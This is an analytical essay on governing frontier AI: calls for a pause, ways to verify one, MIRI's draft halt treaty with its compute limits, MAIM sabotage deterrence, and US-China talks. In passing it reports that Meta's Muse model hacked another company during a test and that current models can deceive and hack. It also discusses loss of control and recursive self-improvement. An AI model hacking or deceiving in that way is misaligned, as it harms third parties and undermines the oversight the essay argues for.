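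In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei now asks for a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, and include broader measures to pace frontier AI development. UA.News reports that developers would have to assess the risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and that a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. Congress has not adopted these proposals.

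None of the commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, mentions slowing down. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee these measures. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also does not name a common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose an auditor and standard that suit it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism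 and self-policing.

### The case against slowing down

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The best argument for this view is that a pause by careful developers lets careless or hostile ones get ahead. If the leader's system had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, its rival's had a 10% chance, and the leader had an 80% chance of finishing first, the overall risk would be 6%. If a long pause made the leader's system perfectly safe but cut its chance of finishing first to 40%, the overall risk would still be 6%.

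The same calculation can support a shorter pause. If the leader still had a 75% chance of finishing first and the pause cut the risk from its own system to 2%, the overall risk would fall to 4%. So the argument is strong against a long pause by one company with a small lead, but weaker against a short pause or one that rivals share. It also assumes that the winner controls what it has built, which is the point in dispute. The usual answer to concerns about rivals in China is a deal like nuclear arms agreements, with limits on both sides and ways to check them, as Fortune (2026) notes.

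Trump also called fear of AI a hoax, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. His argument would explain why AI leaders want rules, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks companies can deal with the danger on their own. In September he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). This approach lets each company fix its own problems without holding back companies that have none. It works best when an unsafe product drives customers away. But in August Meta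 disclosed that Muse had hacked another company during a test. The victim was not a customer, and the harm came from testing rather than a product on sale, so commercial pressure would not reliably have prevented it.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, argued in 2025 that developers should work on AI safety in the open rather than ask the public to trust a few closed companies. The same year David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that would hurt start-ups. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies this objection to pacing. It argues that established companies can afford evaluators and audits while newcomers may not survive the expense, and that slower progress at the frontier would protect whoever was already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours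 regulation but shares this suspicion because Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

The companies' motives are a good reason not to let them write the rules, but a poor reason to have no rules. A law could exempt developers that spend less than a high threshold on training, so that start-ups paid nothing. A public body could choose the evaluators and charge the companies for them. Openness would help outsiders find faults, as Huang says, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

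Amodei acknowledges that a pause would also delay medical cures. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers have something to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is wrong and the extra time doesn't help, patients would wait longer for nothing. A pause is therefore easier to justify when the developer has said which safety work it will finish.

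### How to tell whether a pause is real

A data centre training a new model looks the same from the outside as one answering questions. Outsiders can watch for new products, but these appear months after the work behind them. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure of 1.9 on the same index by adding models the company had not yet released (Infobae). An outsider who saw only released models could easily mistake a fast period for a slow one.

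The best evidence of a pause would be a record of how the developer used its computers. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its computing power for pretraining, 30% for other work to make its models more capable, and 10% for safety. It announces a pause and stops all pretraining. A press release saying that pretraining had stopped would be true whatever the developer did with the idle computers. If it moves them to the other capability work, it still uses 90% of its computing power for capabilities. If it switches them off or gives them to the safety teams, the share falls to 30%.

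Companies keep their computing and training records secret. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives such information as an example of what it will not publish because it is commercially sensitive, and offers evaluators deep access instead. An evaluator could confirm a pause without revealing the details, for instance by certifying that capability work had fallen by at least half. It would need to see the records for every data centre the company uses, including rented ones, and speak privately to staff.

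The public would still have to trust the evaluator. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's redactions make METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) harder for others to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The risk of helping other developers speed up is a fair reason to hide a training method, but a weaker reason to hide a figure such as the total computing power in use during a pause. Companies also choose their own evaluators, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

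OpenAI has promised to publish one measure of its progress, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had ten equally likely choices. If OpenAI claimed to have paused and the score of its best internal model kept falling, the claim would be hard to believe. A flat score would be weaker evidence of a pause, because training by reward can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The figures would also need to cover unreleased models, and someone outside OpenAI would have to check them.

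A pause should also end only when the company meets a test it cannot quietly relax. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. Vague conditions for resuming work leave the same room for disagreement. An outside evaluator can check whether agents in a test environment can still reach the internet, and whether an alarm sounds within 30 minutes when they try, but not whether OpenAI is "confident" in its safeguards.

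## Agreeing, checking and enforcing a halt between states

If only American companies paused, developers in other countries could continue. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next developer might need a couple of years. A halt (a stop imposed by law or treaty with no fixed end) would therefore have to cover almost every country, and each government would want proof that the others were complying.

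### What a halt has to control

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues, who work with Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the technical requirements for a halt. Governments might have to restrict training new models, running existing ones (inference), and post-training, which is further training that gives a model new abilities. Which restrictions are needed depends on how far AI has advanced. If no dangerous model exists yet, restricting the training of new models may be enough. Once a dangerous model exists, that restriction would not stop anyone from running it or from training it further with relatively few chips.

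Each capacity has its own measures. Barnett and colleagues grade the technology for a measure as high if no technical obstacle remains, medium if it needs significant work before real use, and low if it has no working prototype or important details are undefined.

| To restrict | Governments could | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Limit the computing power of each training run | High |
| Training | Require chips that run models but cannot train them efficiently | Medium |
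| Running | Give only selected users access to dangerous models | High |
| Running | Make developers protect model weights from theft | Medium |
| Running | Require models that work only on particular hardware | Low |
| Further training | Stop developers from publishing the weights of risky models | High |
| Further training | Require models that nobody can retrain for dangerous tasks | Low |

The grades show that the tools for controlling further training are weak once a model's weights are public, because nobody has built the only safeguard in the table that would remain. The grades don't cover whether governments would agree to these measures.

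Most of the measures work through chips, which are expensive physical objects that only a few factories can make. Barnett and colleagues also consider a simpler plan, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. There are only dozens of advanced chip plants, and rival states could tell without entering a plant whether it had shut down, using satellite images and electricity use. But a moratorium would leave existing chips in use, so it would achieve less the longer governments wait. In mid-2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, and much of that growth has probably already happened.

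### The draft agreement

In November 2025 the same team published a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council, which could admit others. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a chip performs. It would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so the ban would cover new models much weaker than today's best. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe.

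Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would search sales records, electricity data and intelligence reports for existing chips, encourage whistleblowers, and inspect sites at short notice. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

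The draft would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify, with exemptions for specific uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, since a new method would suggest that someone had done prohibited research.

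States outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and on the equipment for making them. A state that tried to build superintelligence could expect diplomatic pressure, then economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could disrupt its project by other means, possibly including sabotage in the extreme case.

The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them only when researchers have spent years solving alignment problems and agree on which methods work, and when governments can control misuse. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but doubt it would be enough.

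They also wrote that governments would need more invasive controls if they waited until AI could do much of AI research. That point may be close, judging by the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, so a halt agreed now would probably have to restrict how developers use existing models as well as the training of new ones.

### How many chips the limit allows

An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If training achieves 40% of that rate, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, one chip would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 29,000 days, to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

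| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

These times depend on the assumptions. If the chips used 8-bit numbers, which double their speed, and ran at 50% efficiency, all the times in the table would fall by 60%, and 16 chips would reach the upper limit in two years.

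The table shows a gap between the two rules. Someone with 16 chips at an unmonitored site could pass 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in under three weeks. That run would legally need approval, but no inspector would be there to notice it. The cap on chips protects the upper limit much better, since in a year the same owner would get only a fifth of the way to 10<sup>24</sup>. But 20 owners with 16 chips each could get there in three months if they linked their machines over the internet without losing speed. In practice they would lose some speed, but the agreement would still need a rule against linking machines this way.

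### Why a fixed limit would not last

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the number they need falls by a factor of r each year, a limit that starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP has to fall to 10<sup>24</sup>/r<sup>t</sup> after t years to rule out the same capabilities. Scher and colleagues set r at 3. Other estimates are higher, and under those the limit would have to fall much faster.

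| Years since the start | Limit needed at 3 times a year | Time to reach it on 16 H100s | Limit needed at 16 times a year | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 years | 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 603 days | 6.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 113 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 201 days | 3.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 7 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 67 days | 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 11 hours |

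Over three years, the limit would have to fall 27-fold at the lower rate of 3 times a year and about 4,100-fold at the higher rate of 16 times a year. The cap of 16 chips would also have to shrink, dropping below one chip during the third year at the lower rate and reaching one chip after twelve months at the higher rate. Governments would then have to monitor powerful home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if possible.

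The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. Scher later argued, in an informal analysis of benchmark scores, that the computing power needed to match an existing model falls much faster, by a factor of 16 or more a year. The disagreement is partly about what to count, since developers who are catching up not only use better algorithms but also have better training data and can train on the answers of stronger models. By contrast, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured improvement appears only in very large training runs, and that small models have gained far less.

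For a treaty, the speed of catching up seems more relevant, because a violator would mostly be trying to reproduce abilities that already exist. A halt would slow this somewhat by ending the supply of stronger models to copy. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, someone with a small hidden cluster would also gain less than the table suggests. These are reasons to measure the rate regularly, but negotiators who relied on a factor of 3 could find their limit obsolete within a year or two.

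Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computing power needed 7.2-fold. Another such discovery could undo about two years of adjustment before inspectors knew about it.

One remedy is to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve, and Anthony Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that an international agency should have the power to do this. But each reduction would bring more companies and universities under inspection, so it would meet more resistance than the last.

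The other remedy is the ban on research, without which the limit can hardly last for decades. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year, the limit would have to fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. If the ban slowed improvement to 1.3-fold a year, the limit would have to fall only about 14-fold. The ban is also the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper and email it abroad. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

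### Checking compliance

A government that suspects a rival of secretly training a model would need to know whether all the rival's chips are on the register, what those chips are doing, and whether the rival's scientists are working on forbidden methods.

| What inspectors need to know | What they can do today | What needs new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Follow shipments and count chips on site | Chips that prove their location remotely |
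| Whether chips are training a model | Stay in the data centre, measure the machines from outside and limit the connections between them | Tamper-resistant chips that report or block training |
| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use spies | AI auditors that check the work without revealing its secrets |

The biggest data centres use hundreds of megawatts, and nobody can hide one from a satellite. But 1,000 H100s need only about 1.4 megawatts with cooling, roughly as much as 1,000 American homes, and could go unnoticed in an ordinary factory. They could exceed the upper limit in a month, so inspectors would have to track chips from the plants that make them.

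The millions of chips already sold are the harder problem. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s and inspectors registered 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could still perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in seven hours. Since the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, Scher and colleagues reject the idea that governments could ignore old chips because new ones will soon outnumber them.

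Inspection is easier once chips are on the register. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later repeat part of the calculation and see whether the result matched the owner's account. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre were doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

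Special hardware could replace much of this inspection and let owners use their chips more freely, but Barnett and colleagues rate its readiness as low. Both sides would also have to trust it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip, which the company denied building. China would be very unlikely to accept an American-designed monitor inside its chips unless its own engineers could examine how it was made, and the United States would demand the same.

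Until such hardware exists, verification would mean stationing foreign inspectors beside the world's most valuable computers. The inspectors might steal model weights or learn trade secrets, a risk that Scher and colleagues accept. Governments could reduce this risk by limiting inspectors to viewing records on the owner's premises and barring them from taking copies.

### How far nuclear arms control is a guide

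*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The comparison is encouraging in some ways. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few expensive plants that depend on specialised equipment. Hostile states have also accepted intrusive inspections. Under a 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors lived beside an American missile plant for years, and American inspectors beside a Soviet one.

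Chips are harder to control than uranium in other respects. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that inspectors can pick up with a swab, while a deleted training run may leave no trace. A country can do without weapons-grade uranium, but its hospitals and banks may depend on the same chips that could train a forbidden model.

Those chips could also be used for a banned training run without being converted first. Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran so that Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb if it broke the deal. A country that expelled inspectors from data centres holding a million H100s could complete a training run a thousand times above the limit in about 29 days. Other governments would have that long to notice, agree on a response and make it work. Scher and colleagues discuss getting rid of the chips and the factories that make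 them, which a violator might need a decade to rebuild, but they prefer to let people keep the benefits of existing AI.

States would also gain more by cheating on a halt than by cheating on a nuclear arms treaty. A nuclear power that hid ten extra warheads gained little while its rival still had a thousand, but a state that secretly built a controllable superintelligence might be able to dominate everyone else. Inspectors would therefore need to make far fewer mistakes.

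The record of arms control is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Iraq hid a nuclear programme from inspectors who visited only the sites it had declared, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sought wider access after the programme was discovered in 1991. These cases support MIRI's insistence on looking for undeclared chips. The record also shows that an imperfect treaty can be useful, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today although many more could have built them.

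### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also try to restrain one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that any state will sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival try to dominate the world with AI or risk losing control of it. In their account, no state makes the attempt because each knows its own project is vulnerable.

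The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then move to attacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to missile strikes. To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to avoid attacking harmless ones. They also propose export controls and better security to keep powerful AI from terrorists, whom threats of sabotage would not deter.

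The threat of sabotage deters a state from bidding for dominance only if sabotage is likely enough. Suppose a successful bid is worth 100 to the state, a sabotaged bid is worth −30, and holding back is worth 20. If the chance of sabotage is q, the bid is worth 100 − 130q on average, so the state holds back only if q is above about 62%.

The rival must also be willing to attack. Suppose it would lose 100 if the bid succeeded, and 30 from retaliation if it sabotaged the project. If sabotage always works, attacking makes sense once the rival thinks the project has more than a 30% chance of succeeding otherwise. If sabotage works half the time, that threshold rises to 60%. A state that is unsure what it has seen, and doubts that sabotage will work, may do nothing until it is too late.

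Critics doubt that states could monitor each other's AI projects well enough. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that data centres and chip purchases are poor signs of how close a project is to superintelligence, because a new algorithm could matter more than either. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that leading projects need enormous data centres and large staffs, which foreign spies can penetrate, and that deterrence needs only enough visibility to make a bid for superintelligence look too risky. Their reply is persuasive for today's largest projects, but it will become less so if the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of 3 each year, and even less so if the factor is 16.

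It is also unclear when a state should strike. AI improves in many small steps, and by the time a rival's system is plainly dangerous it may be able to defend itself. David Abecassis of the MIRI team argued that states would have to act early enough for sabotage still to work. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest watching for an "intelligence recursion", their term for full recursive self-improvement. But developers are moving towards this gradually, and two governments could easily disagree about whether a company had reached it.

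The most serious objection concerns escalation. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND pointed out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM depends on attacking first, in peacetime. Attacking a data centre in this way would be a preventive strike, which a sudden shift in power encourages. The victim might strike back. A state that feared such a strike might also bury or scatter its data centres, which would make its work harder to see and its rivals more nervous. Even a 2% chance each year that someone strikes by mistake adds up to 18% over ten years.

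Supporters of MAIM answer that states could start with mild, deniable measures, and that governments able to sabotage a threatening project will consider it whether or not anyone recommends the doctrine. They are probably right, but this makes MAIM more convincing as a description of how states may behave than as a plan for keeping the peace. The threat of sabotage would be safer if it backed an agreement, because inspections would give each side better evidence than spying can, and the agreement would provide milder penalties to use first.

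### The dangers of a halt

A halt would give a few governments great power over science. Under MIRI's draft, a council that began with two members would decide which research the rest of the world could do, and officials would track individual scientists. A government could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeyed between one and ten people. That comparison favours a halt only if the superintelligence would obey someone, and it does not justify leaving the council unchecked. Giving other states a vote, publishing the council's decisions and requiring courts to approve the surveillance of researchers would all reduce the danger.

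Another risk of a halt is that some projects continue in secret. As with a voluntary pause, careful developers would stop while careless ones might continue, and those working in secret would have no outside experts to point out their mistakes. Suppose open competition carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a secret project that succeeded would carry a 30% chance. If a secret project had a 20% chance of succeeding under the halt, the overall risk would be 6%, still lower than 10%. The halt would be more dangerous than open competition if the chance of a secret project succeeding were above one third.

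A halt could also be dangerous if it collapsed. MIRI's draft allows factories to keep making chips as long as the coalition tracks them. If the stock of chips doubled every year and the agreement collapsed after five, developers could immediately use 32 times as much computing power as when they stopped. AI capabilities might then advance faster than at any point before the halt. Stopping chip production as well would prevent this, but at a much higher economic cost.

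A halt would deny patients treatments that more advanced AI might have found. Suppose such systems would save a million lives a year that existing AI and specialised programs could not. Ten million more people would then die during a ten-year halt. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, about 82 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive, so the halt would be worthwhile if it reduced that risk by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. But researchers would have to learn to control advanced systems without being legally allowed to build any.

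### Where the American-Chinese dialogue stands

No agreement of this kind is under negotiation. The United States and China have started to talk about the risks of AI, but so far as part of their trade relations. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States that week, both governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

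The United States and China have modest aims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in November that the two countries would share testing methods and have a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country might trigger an alert. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert. Congress has not yet passed a national reporting law, so an American warning might depend on what a company chose to disclose.

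聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. It is unclear whether the round took place, and neither government appears to have announced results by early December.

Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Neither side has explained how anyone would check compliance or what counts as a major operation, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for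 continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His call covers more than weapons but does not commit China to anything specific.

Neither government seems to want a halt. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both favour regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, yet he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Chinese specialists at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the calls by Amodei and Altman to slow down. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development came first and that restrictions should target systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals.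 Another speaker, Gong Ke, recommended safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. The incident channel would need such reports, so there is some common ground even without agreement on how fast to develop AI.

Chip policy is dividing the United States and China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent says Chinese firms are ordering few of the H200s they can still buy from Nvidia while China builds its own chip industry. American controls may slow Chinese developers for now. But if China succeeds in building that industry, advanced chips will come from more factories, some of them beyond American influence, and a future agreement will be harder to verify.

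Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027 (Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026)). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that relations allow. Scher and colleagues expected a halt to begin with small confidence-building steps, and a working incident channel could be one. The channel would need agreed thresholds, technical staff on both sides and a few real warnings before either government had much reason to trust the other with inspections.
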